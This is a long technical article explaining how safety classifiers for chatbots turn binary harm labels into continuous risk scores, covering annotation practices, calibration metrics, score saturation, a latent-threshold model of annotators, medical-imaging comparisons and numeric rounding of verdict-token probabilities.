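# Continuous risk scores from binary harm labels in safety classifiers

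## Safety classifiers, binary labels and the need for a score

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a prompt, a response or an image is harmful. Companies that offer chatbots run one alongside the language model to check what the user sends, what the model writes back, or both. Many safety classifiers are now language models themselves, called guard models, which are fine-tuned to read a conversation and output a verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that a guard model usually first decides between safe and unsafe, then names a kind of harm only if the verdict is unsafe. The application can then refuse the flagged request or withhold the flagged response.

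Most safety classifiers learn from binary labels that mark each input as safe (0) or harmful (1). They usually also output a score that is higher for riskier inputs, and the people who deploy them use it for much more than yes-or-no decisions. Because the training labels don't give degrees of risk, it is not obvious what the score measures or how reliable it is.

### How annotators make a binary label

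Labeling starts with a written policy. For *Aegis2.0*, a dataset of 34,248 exchanges between people and language models, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) wrote a policy with 12 core harm categories, including violence, harassment and illegal weapons. Each category has rules for what to include and exclude, along with examples of hard cases. Twelve annotators used the policy, and every item received at least three annotations. Annotators could choose "Safe", one or more harm categories, or "Needs Caution" if the context didn't settle whether the text was safe. Agreement between annotators was about 74%.

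Ghosh and colleagues discard nearly all of that detail before training. They count every harm category as unsafe and "Needs Caution" as safe, then take a majority vote. A prompt that two of three annotators call unsafe therefore gets the same label, 1, as one that all three call unsafe, and a prompt that left all three unsure gets the same 0 as a plainly harmless request. They acknowledge that treating "Needs Caution" as safe is a choice, because a gaming assistant can tolerate dark humour that a business product cannot, and a stricter developer could map the category to unsafe instead. How to count tied votes is also a choice, and *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), which reuses the same dataset, counts them as unsafe.

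In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the test portion of WildGuardMix, another widely used dataset, from 1,725 prompt–response pairs with three annotators each. Agreement was moderate at best. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the response was. *WildGuard* also uses the majority vote, and it leaves out items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an allowed answer. A score near the middle would surely have been right for those items.

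The training portion of WildGuardMix, with 86,759 items, relies much less on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, labelled synthetic items, and OpenAI's moderation service labelled prompts from real conversations. When Rao and colleagues audited 500 of the GPT-4 labels against human votes, the two matched on 92% of items for prompt harm and 82% for response harm. In *Aegis2.0*, annotators judged whole conversations to keep the task manageable, so where they voted unsafe, a jury of three language models decided whether the response itself was harmful. Whether some inputs are labelled "harmful" therefore depends on the labelling procedure.

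Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) needed graded training data for *FlexGuard* and found that most public moderation datasets have only category tags and binary labels, though a few also grade severity. Binary labels are probably more common because they are quick to assign, most applications end in a yes-or-no action, and the standard benchmarks score against binary labels. Intermediate grades also need definitions, which are hard to write. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), one of the exceptions, annotators relabelled WildGuardMix prompts with two extra categories for borderline cases, using their own judgment rather than explicit cut-offs.

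### What a deployment does with a graded number

The simplest way to use a score is to set a threshold and flag any input that scores at or above it. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a guard model that answers yes-or-no questions about content, sets the threshold at 0.5, but a deployer can choose a different one.

A score also lets the system do more than block or allow. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a three-action policy for Bangla prompts. The guard refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if its uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the most likely class, is at least 0.45, and allows it if not. This policy needs a classifier with at least three classes. With only safe and unsafe, a prompt below 0.43 for unsafe would be above 0.57 for safe, so its uncertainty would be below 0.43 and it would never go to review.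 An alternative profile uses the same model but lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, which catches more harmful prompts but causes more false alarms.

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation service, suggests filtering content, routing requests to human reviewers and intervening with accounts that submit flagged material. It advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions. If reviewers have time for only 200 of 5,000 cases, the score only has to rank the worst 200 above the rest. A developer who wants to warn some users and block others needs two thresholds, perhaps 0.6 for the warning and 0.9 for the block, so the values of the scores matter as well as their order.

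Platforms also differ in how strict they are. The social network X permits consensual adult content with the proper label, while some Reddit communities forbid it, and Ding and colleagues use the contrast to argue that one fixed line between safe and unsafe cannot serve every platform. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters in its Gemini API, describes how developers can choose to block few, some or most of the doubtful cases in each category. The filters are off by default in recent models. The guide gives the example of a developer of video game dialogue who may want to let more "dangerous" content through. Moving a threshold takes far less work than relabelling a dataset and retraining. But a looser threshold helps the developer only if it lets the milder cases through first, which depends on what the score measures.

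### Three things a risk score can mean

*Label probability* is the probability that an input would receive the label "harmful" under the labelling procedure in use. For example, on a platform that forbids insults, one user tells another that his haircut looks stupid. Every annotator labels the comment "harmful" because it violates the policy, so its label probability is close to 1, although the harm is trivial.

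*Severity* is how bad the harm is, as distinct from how sure one is that the input is harmful. Suppose someone asks which household chemicals give off a toxic gas when mixed. The question may come from a parent storing cleaning products safely, and most annotators might label it harmless, giving it a label probability of, say, 0.3. But if the person asking intends harm, somebody could die. A threshold of 0.5 on label probability blocks the haircut remark and allows the chemistry question.

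*Outcome risk* is the probability that a response the model is still writing will be harmful when finished. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the model has so far written "The quickest way in without a key is to". Those words are harmless, but the response could continue with a suggestion to call roadside assistance or with instructions for defeating the lock. If three in ten of the likely continuations are harmful, the outcome risk is 0.3.

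Commercial services mostly report something close to label probability. Each OpenAI category score represents the model's confidence that the input contains that category of content. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which indicates reasonable confidence that the picture shows violence but not that it does any damage. When an application streams a response as the model writes it, the service supplies scores only once the full text exists, so it gives no estimate of outcome risk.

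Google states that the Gemini API filters on probability, not severity. It illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The filter might give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find the second worse. Google's cloud platform reports the two separately. A sample output in Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked response with a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43 for dangerous content. When a developer calls the platform from code, the filter by default blocks if either score reaches the chosen level, whereas the filter in the web console uses only probability. Two developers who both block at "medium" can therefore be applying different rules.

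### From logits to error rates

Inside a classifier, each possible answer first gets a logit, a raw number that can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a guard with the two answers "unsafe" and "safe", it is

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

where the two z's are the logits. Only their difference matters: logits of 2 and 0 give 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. In a guard model this quantity is the verdict-token probability, the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe" against "safe" as its answer. Some guards use other pairs of words, such as "yes" and "no", and the calculation is the same.

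An invented dataset shows how people measure the quality of such scores. It has 100 inputs, of which 52 are harmful and 48 are safe. A classifier gives 60 inputs a score of 0.95, and 48 of those are harmful. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.10, and 4 of those are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the 60 inputs that scored 0.95.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
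| Recall (true-positive rate) | Share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags | 48 of 52, or 92% |
| False-positive rate | Share of safe inputs that the classifier flags | 12 of 48, or 25% |
| Precision | Share of flagged inputs that are harmful | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.86 |

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful. Here it is 52%. If 1% of live traffic were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, only about 3.6% of flagged inputs would be harmful, and reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. Production systems therefore run at a low false-positive rate, and many evaluations report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful inputs a classifier catches when its threshold is just high enough to keep the false-positive rate within a limit,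 often 1%. In the example this recall is zero, because getting the false-positive rate below 25% requires a threshold above 0.95, and the classifier flags nothing at that threshold.

Real guards can come close to this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. This crowding of scores near zero and one is called saturation.

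### Ranking well and being calibrated

The measures in the table are all computed at a single threshold. To evaluate the whole ranking, researchers often use AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. AUPRC is high when harmful inputs tend to score above safe ones, whatever the exact scores are. Calibration is a separate property that describes how well scores match observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are labeled "harmful".

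A classifier can have either property without the other. Halving every score in a calibrated classifier leaves the order, and therefore AUPRC, unchanged, but the classifier is no longer calibrated. A classifier that gives all 100 inputs in the example a score of 0.52 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on six public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average AUPRC, 94.1 out of 100, against 87.3 for Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 9.5% against Qwen3Guard's 13.8% on those benchmarks plus a set of harmless prompts.

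Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed frequency over groups of similarly scored inputs, with each group weighted by its size. In the example, the 60 inputs at 0.95 turn out harmful 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The 40 inputs at 0.10 turn out harmful 10% of the time, which leaves no gap. So

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$$

or 9%. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 would bring it to zero without changing which inputs the classifier flags at 0.5.

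Two other measures compare each score directly with its label. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the label (0 or 1), which is 0.146 here. Log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, which is 0.51 here. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the 12 safe inputs with a score of 0.95 account for 70% of its total. Both measures depend on how well a classifier separates harmful from safe inputs as well as on its calibration, so a better Brier score alone does not prove better calibration.

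ECE comes in two versions, so readers comparing figures need to know which one each paper used. The calculation above groups inputs by unsafe score and counts how many are harmful. The other version groups them by the classifier's confidence in its chosen answer and counts how often that answer was right, so an unsafe score of 0.10 becomes a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.90. Both versions give 0.09 for the 100 inputs, but they can differ because the confidence version puts very high and very low unsafe scores into the same group, where opposite errors cancel. Suppose the 40 low-scoring inputs had scores of 0.05 and none was harmful. Grouping by unsafe score gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Grouping by confidence puts all 100 inputs together at 0.95, with 88 correct verdicts, and gives 0.07. Liu and colleagues, Lek and colleagues and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*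 define the confidence version, so their figures can understate the error in the unsafe score, which is the number a deployer sets a threshold on.

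## What a classifier can learn from yes-or-no labels

A classifier can learn a graded score from binary labels because annotators don't always agree. Suppose a dataset contains 100 nearly identical prompts, and annotators labelled 70 of them harmful (1) and 30 safe (0). A classifier that can't tell the prompts apart has to give them all the same score. If it trains on log loss, as most classifiers do, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.7.

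### Why log loss leads to the label probability

Take an input with label probability p, and a classifier that gives it the score s. The expected log loss is

$$L(s) = -p\ln s - (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

The first term covers the cases where the label turns out to be "harmful" and the second the cases where it is "safe". The derivative is

$$L'(s) = \frac{s-p}{s(1-s)}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the loss falls as s rises towards p and grows again once s passes it. The minimum is at s = p. For the 100 prompts, the average loss is 0.61 at a score of 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. The extra loss from using s instead of p is

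$$L(s)-L(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{s} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-s}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when s equals p.

Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the idea using a forecaster whose reward depends on her forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if announcing the probability she believes maximises her expected reward, and strictly proper if announcing any other probability lowers it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that most later work minimises a loss instead, so log loss is their logarithmic score with the sign reversed. The Brier score is also strictly proper.

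Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any score above 0.5 produces the same 70 correct verdicts on the 100 prompts, so 0.7 does no better than 0.6 or 0.9. The absolute difference between score and label is not proper at all. Its average over the 100 prompts is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s, which is smallest at s = 1, so a classifier that minimised it would give a score of 1 to prompts on which the annotators split 70 to 30.

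The derivation assumes that the classifier can set each input's score independently and has seen enough labels to determine each p. In practice, a prompt usually appears once in the training data, with one label. The network has to pool prompts that it represents similarly, and its score is roughly the share of "harmful" labels among them. If it can't distinguish a sarcastic threat from a real one, both get the average of their labels. More data and a more flexible model bring the score closer to the label probability of the individual prompt.

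When the model is not flexible enough to get every score right, the choice of loss affects which errors it makes. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted sum over all the thresholds at which somebody might act on the forecast. The Brier score weights every threshold q equally. The logarithmic score weights q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5. Training on log loss therefore heavily emphasizes scores near 0 and 1.

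The ideal score doesn't measure severity. If every annotator would give an input the same label, its ideal score is 0 or 1. An ideal classifier would therefore give both a forbidden insult about a haircut and a working recipe for nerve gas a score of about 1. More yes-or-no labels won't separate the two scores, because better training moves both closer to 1.

### An annotator with a cutoff

Label probability can still say something about severity if annotators hesitate more over mild cases than over serious ones. The latent-threshold model is a simple way to describe this. Each input has a severity on a scale from 0 to 100, which nobody observes directly. An annotator perceives the severity plus some random noise, and answers "harmful" if the sum exceeds a cutoff. With normally distributed noise,

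$$P(Y=1\mid \text{severity}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{severity}-\text{cutoff}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table uses a cutoff of 40 and a σ of 10. Its last column gives the probability that at least three of five independent annotators answer "harmful".

| Severity | Label probability, one annotator | Label probability, majority of five |
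|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 70 | 0.9987 | 0.99999998 |
| 90 | 0.9999997 | 1 (to 18 decimal places) |

With one annotator, the label probability rises by 0.34 between severity 40 and 50, but by only 0.0013 between 70 and 90. A platform that wants to be slightly stricter than the original policy, with a cutoff of 30, can flag everything that scores 0.16 or more. To allow severity 70 and block severity 90, however, it needs a threshold between 0.9987 and 0.9999997.

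In principle that would work, since Φ always increases and the corresponding logits, 6.6 and 15.1, are far apart. But the training data contain almost no evidence about the difference. Among 10,000 items of severity 70, about 13 would carry the label "safe". At severity 90, we would need about 3.5 million items to expect one. Annotators who press the wrong button 1% of the time would hide even this evidence, because the probabilities of a "harmful" label would become 0.9887 and 0.9900. A real network may still give the worse item a higher logit, perhaps because it contains more of the words that go with the label "harmful", but that is extrapolation, and we can't confirm it from the labels.

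The same happens far below the cutoff, where severities of 0 and 10 both get label probabilities under 0.002. Noise helps separate such severities. If σ were 20 instead of 10, severities 70 and 90 would have label probabilities of 0.93 and 0.99, and a large dataset could tell them apart. If σ were zero, the score would jump from 0 to 1 at the cutoff and would not distinguish severities on the same side of it. So when a team rewrites its policy until annotators stop disagreeing, the labels become more reliable but contain less information about severity.

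Majority voting has a similar effect. If each of five annotators answers "harmful" with probability p, the majority does so with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

which turns 0.84 into 0.97. With one annotator, label probabilities lie between 0.05 and 0.95 for severities from about 24 to 56. With a majority of five, that range shrinks to about 31 to 49. A classifier trained on the votes learns the probability that a majority says "harmful", and this is a steeper function of severity than the probability that one person does.

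*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the general case. In its model, all annotators judge an input by the same weighted sum of its features, and the probability of a positive label rises with that sum. The latent-threshold model has this form if severity is such a sum. The paper compares logistic regression on all the individual labels with the same regression on majority votes. Given enough data and normally distributed features, the individual labels yield the correct weights, while the votes yield weights that point in the correct direction but are too large by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of annotators. An input provides much information about the size of the weights only if its label probability is near one half, and the share of inputs for which the majority vote is that uncertain shrinks in inverse proportion to the same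 square root.

Cheng and colleagues also find that if annotators don't behave as the regression assumes, adding more of them stops improving the direction learned from individual labels but keeps slowly improving the direction learned from votes. A dataset builder who cares only about the yes-or-no verdict might therefore reasonably prefer the vote. Individual labels are better for a graded score, and the builder can train on the share of annotators who chose "harmful" as a soft label.

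### Do annotators share a scale?

Eye doctors have been well documented applying different cutoffs to the same scale. In retinopathy of prematurity, the blood vessels of a premature baby's retina grow abnormally, and doctors grade them as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus". In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues attributed experts' disagreement about the grade to different cutoffs on a continuous spectrum of abnormality.

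Two companion papers share that main title. In one, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) had graders compare images with each other, and the resulting severity rankings correlated at 0.97 on average, even though experts agreed poorly on the grades. In the other, Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017) compared expert gradings from 2007 and 2016. Agreement on grades was weak in both years, with mean weighted kappas of 0.36 and 0.22, but the severity rankings of the two groups correlated at 0.94. The later experts gave higher grades to the same images, which in the model's terms is a lower cutoff on an unchanged scale. *Variability in plus disease* also found random variation of the kind the model calls noise. Some individual examiners were inconsistent in how severe a case had to be before they called it "plus".

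It is less clear that people share a scale for harmful text. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram comments that five annotators had each graded as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments that a majority considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity grade. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Fleiss' kappa does, was 0.32 for all four grades across all comments and 0.19 for the three severity grades across those 9,553.

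Some of that drop is expected because leaving out the harmless comments removes the easy decisions. Annotators can also disagree about grades while agreeing about order, as the eye doctors did. But "how harmful is this comment?" is a broader question than "how abnormal are these blood vessels?", and two careful people might rank a racist joke and a vague threat in opposite orders. The single severity scale in the latent-threshold model is an assumption that probably holds better within a topic than across topics.

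### When the order of the scores is the order of severity

If the cutoff and the noise are the same for every input, more severe inputs are more likely to be labeled harmful, so an ideal score ranks inputs by severity. A reviewer who starts at the top of the list then sees the worst cases first, except where scores at the extremes are nearly tied.

The classifier can rank examples in the wrong order of severity when topics differ in how ambiguous they are. Suppose the cutoff is 40 for both insults and questions about household chemicals, but insults are easy to judge, with a σ of 5, and the chemistry questions are hard, with a σ of 20. An insult of severity 50 then gets a label probability of 0.98, while a chemistry question of severity 60 gets 0.84, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag only the insult. Below the cutoff, the bias reverses. At severity 30, the insult scores 0.02 and the chemistry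 question 0.31, so the classifier raises more false alarms about chemistry.

Scores can also misrank severity when categories have different cutoffs. A company might set its policy cutoff at 20 for sexual content and 50 for violence. With a σ of 10 for both, sexual content of severity 35 scores 0.93, and violent content of severity 55 scores 0.69. This ordering reflects the policy accurately, so a deployer with the same priorities as the company may be happy with it, but a deployer who wants one scale of harm would not be.

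Collecting more binary labels doesn't solve the problem. The label probability depends on severity, cutoff and noise only through (severity − cutoff)/σ. With a cutoff of 40, an input of severity 50 with a σ of 10 and an input of severity 60 with a σ of 20 both have a label probability of 0.84, so more labels would not distinguish them. Separate thresholds for each topic help somewhat, because the order within a topic is correct as long as noise and cutoff are constant there. But setting thresholds that correspond to the same severity in every topic requires someone to compare severity across topics directly.

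### Why trained networks saturate further than the labels require

So far we have assumed an ideal classifier, which gives a score near 1 only if nearly everyone would call the input "harmful". Trained networks also give scores near 1 to some inputs on which annotators are split.

One reason is that training data are often separable, which means that some setting of the weights puts every harmful training item on one side of the decision boundary and every safe one on the other. With such a setting, multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 always reduces the log loss. For an item on the correct side, a logit difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 for the correct label and a loss of 0.13. A difference of 4 gives 0.98 and 0.02, and a difference of 8 gives 0.9997 and 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so no setting of the weights minimizes it.

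Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 what happens when gradient descent trains logistic regression, the simplest classifier that uses log loss, on separable data. The weights grow without bound, while their direction converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) restates this result. If training continued forever, the score of every input off the boundary would approach 0 or 1.

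Wu and colleagues then study a case much closer to moderation, in which the labels are noisy but the model has at least as many parameters as training examples. No classifier could separate the two classes in the whole population, because the same kind of input can get either label. The training set is still separable, because each item appears once, with one label, and the model has enough parameters to fit every label. Suppose a prompt has a 0.6 probability of being labeled harmful, but its one annotator answered "safe". The training target is then 0, and with enough training the network's score for the prompt will approach 0.

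They prove that gradient descent run to convergence has a persistent calibration error, while gradient descent stopped at the right moment approaches the true label probabilities as the data grow. In their simulation, with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, a suitable stopping point brought both log loss and classification error on new data close to the best achievable. Both got worse as training went on to fit every label. The result shows that confident scores can be an artefact of training length, but it does not provide a practical way to train a guard model, because the proof covers linear models with normally distributed features and picking the stopping point requires knowing the true weights.

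Majority voting makes this worse. Cheng and colleagues note that aggregating labels tends to make a dataset separable, because it removes the stray labels that kept the two classes mixed. Voting therefore steepens the curve that an ideal classifier would learn and makes it easier for a real classifier to overshoot that curve.

Large neural networks behave much as this theory suggests. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, although a small network from the 1990s had been fairly well calibrated. They also saw log loss on new data rise during training while classification error was still falling. Once a network classifies nearly all its training items correctly, it can lower its training loss mainly by becoming more confident, which also makes it more confident in its mistakes on new data. Nearly ten years later, Bisharat and colleagues describe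 neural classifiers as often overconfident.

The guard models that Liu and colleagues tested fit this pattern. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Such high confidence could be justified if most of the prompts were clear-cut, but WildGuard's expected calibration error on them was 19.7%, even though its training data came from the same dataset. Excess confidence from training is a likely cause. Differences in labeling may also have contributed, since language models supplied many of the training labels and people supplied the test labels.

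The damage from saturation depends on its form. If training has multiplied every logit by the same factor, the inputs keep their order, and temperature scaling can undo the change by dividing the logits by a fitted number. If the network has memorised individual labels, inputs near the cutoff have moved up or down depending on which annotator labelled them, and dividing the logits won't restore their order.

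### Tests on medical images

Medical researchers have run some of the most direct tests of whether a network can recover severity from coarse labels, because they can compare its scores with finer judgments not used in training. The labels in these tests have three to five grades, so they carry more information about severity than the yes-or-no labels used to train a safety classifier.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2020) came closest to using yes-or-no labels in *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*. They trained a network on pairs of images, with each pair labeled only as having the same grade or different grades. The network learned to place images so that the distance between them reflected how different they were. To score a new image, they took its median distance from five images that experts had ranked as the most normal. The rank correlation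 between these scores and expert severity rankings was 0.87 for 100 retinal photographs and 0.89 for 100 knee X-rays.

Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because a high overall correlation can come entirely from telling the grades apart. A classifier that sorts images perfectly into three equally common grades, but cannot order the images within a grade, would have a rank correlation of 0.94 with true severity. With two equally common grades, the correlation would be 0.87.

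Li and colleagues also report the correlations within each grade, which are more informative. For retinas, they were 0.41 among normal images, 0.36 among pre-plus and 0.60 among plus. For knees, they ranged from 0.41 to 0.65 across five grades. The network had learned something about severity that its labels did not contain, but much less than the overall figures suggest. The estimates are also rough, with only about 20 knees per grade on average. Among normal retinas, the scores barely rose with severity, much like the flat part of the curve in the latent-threshold model.

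Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, compared several ways of training on such grades. They used 5,611 retinal photographs with three grades, 14,273 knee X-rays with five, and 83,034 mammograms with four grades of breast density. Their simplest model was an ordinary classifier trained on log loss. They turned its output into a continuous score by averaging the grade numbers, weighted by the predicted probability of each grade. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for grades 0, 1 and 2 scores 1.2.

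An ordinal model predicts whether the image is above the first grade, above the second, and so on, instead of choosing among the grades. Each of these yes-or-no questions is a binary label with its own cutoff, and each helps distinguish images around a different severity. Hoebel and colleagues add up the answers to get the score. They also trained regression models, which predict the grade as a number, and twin networks like those of Li and colleagues. They tested every type of model with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network 50 times with parts of it randomly switched off and averages the results.

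| Rank correlation with finer severity measure | Retina | Knee | Breast density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary classifier, with dropout averaging | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Ordinal model | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Ordinal model, with dropout averaging | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Regression | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Regression, with dropout averaging | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

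The ordinary classifier's scores were clearly saturated. They clustered around the whole-number grades and hardly changed over long ranges of severity. Five experts had also rated some of the retinas from 1 to 9. The classifier scored most images rated 1, 2 or 3 near zero, while its scores for images rated 4 covered the entire range. Yet it was very good at the clinical decision. The area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that it scores a random "plus" case above a random milder one, was 0.98. Dropout averaging raised the rank correlation from 0.84 to 0.94 but raised this area only to 0.99, so a test of yes-or-no performance would hardly have distinguished the two models.

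The mammograms are the best evidence that a network can learn more than its labels contain, because Hoebel and colleagues could check 1,892 of them against a continuous density measurement from separate commercial software. The radiologists' own grades had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured density. For the ordinary classifier with dropout averaging, the correlation was 0.80 for its predicted grades and 0.90 for its continuous score. Radiologists often disagree about breasts near the boundary between two grades, and a network trained on 70,293 images can average over that disagreement. Under the latent-threshold model, this is how the score becomes graded.

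## The probability of the word "unsafe" as a risk score

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It has no built-in output for risk, so the usual way to get a risk score is to ask it whether an input is safe or unsafe and compare the probabilities of the two answers at the point where the answer would begin. This score, called the verdict-token probability, takes one pass through the model and works even with general-purpose models not trained for moderation.

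### Reading a score from two logits

The prompt consists of instructions, the input to judge and a request for a verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, also supply the start of the answer, a fragment of structured text that opens a field named "classification", so that the next token has to be the verdict. The model then outputs one logit for each token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 in all. The classifier keeps the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" and ignores the rest. If d is the first minus the second, the softmax simplifies to

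$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The choice of words matters a little because some models split a longer word into pieces, and a first piece such as "un" could also begin "unclear". In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) ask for the letters U and S, and checked that every model they tested treats each letter as one token.

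For a fine-tuned guard model, the probability of the word "unsafe" estimates the label probability, because fine-tuning minimizes log loss on the next token. A general-purpose model isn't trained to predict these labels, so its probability depends on what text tends to follow questions like the one in the prompt, and on whatever its developer taught it about answering questions. That probability might match the judgments of some group of annotators, but the model's training doesn't guarantee it.

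The two-word softmax discards the probability of every other answer. If q is a probability over the whole vocabulary, the score is

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{q_{\text{unsafe}}}{q_{\text{unsafe}}+q_{\text{safe}}}$$

If a model gives 0.03 to "unsafe", 0.01 to "safe" and 0.96 to words that would begin a refusal or a request for more context, the score is 0.75, the same as for a model that gives 0.75 to "unsafe" and 0.25 to "safe". The share that the score discards varies a lot between models. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, three Qwen models gave the two verdict letters a combined probability of more than 99%, but Llama 3.2 gave them only 59% on one benchmark. A low total is worth recording because it shows that the model is not following the instructions well. But it isn't a reliable warning of a wrong verdict, because inputs whose total changed most from prompt to prompt had more mistakes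 in only half of the comparisons.

### Ties from rounding

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 bits of a number's fraction. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so the largest one below 1 is about 0.9961. Any probability above about 0.998, the midpoint between that number and 1, rounds to exactly 1. Inputs with logit differences of 7 and 12 therefore both get a score of 1, although their probabilities are 0.9991 and 0.999994.

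| Number format | Bits for the fraction | Score rounds to 1 above | Logit difference at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.998 | 6.2 |
| FP16, the other common 16-bit format | 10 | 0.9998 | 8.3 |
| 32-bit | 23 | 0.99999997 | 17.3 |

These ties can make it impossible to meet a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose a deployer allows 10 false alarms per 1,000 safe inputs, and 20 of the 1,000 have a score of exactly 1. A threshold of 1 flags all 20, and no higher threshold exists, so the deployer can't flag anything without exceeding the limit. If the deployer had kept the logit differences, they could raise the threshold from 6.2 to 7 or 8 until only 10 safe inputs remained above it, and the guard would still catch the harmful inputs with larger differences.

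In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on search rerankers, models that score how relevant a document is to a query. One of them, Qwen3-Reranker, applies a softmax to two logits, as a guard does. For one query, its top documents scored 1, 0.9961 and 0.9922 in bfloat16, with several documents tied at each value. Converting the logits to 32 bits before the softmax gave the top three documents 0.99948, 0.99933 and 0.99929. On a test of 717 queries, a standard measure of ranking quality could vary by 25.6 points out of 100 depending on how the evaluator ordered tied documents. The conversion, which takes one line of code, reduced that range to 1.1 points.

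At the extremes, 32-bit scores don't preserve the order of the logits, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue. Logit differences of 18 and 19, for example, both give a 32-bit score of 1. Storing the logit difference itself is safer. Ranking by the probability of "safe", lowest first, also works well, because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1.

Neither method can restore a difference between logits that was lost to rounding before the softmax. A bfloat16 number between 32 and 64 is rounded to the nearest 0.25, so logits of 40 and 40.1 both become 40, and the score is 0.5 instead of 0.525. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) explains that this gets worse as logits grow, because the rounding error is proportional to the size of each logit, while the softmax depends only on the difference between them. Using logit differences removes most ties,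 but a model that computes its logits in 16 bits will still produce some.

### Rewording the prompt

Rounding is easier to fix than the effect of the prompt. Weng and colleagues tested seven general-purpose vision-language models, which accept both images and text and have 4 to 30 billion parameters. They ran each model on two benchmarks with binary labels, for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. UnsafeBench has 2,037 test images, 38% of them unsafe, and HoliSafe-Bench has 4,031 pairs of an image and a text query, 43% of them unsafe.

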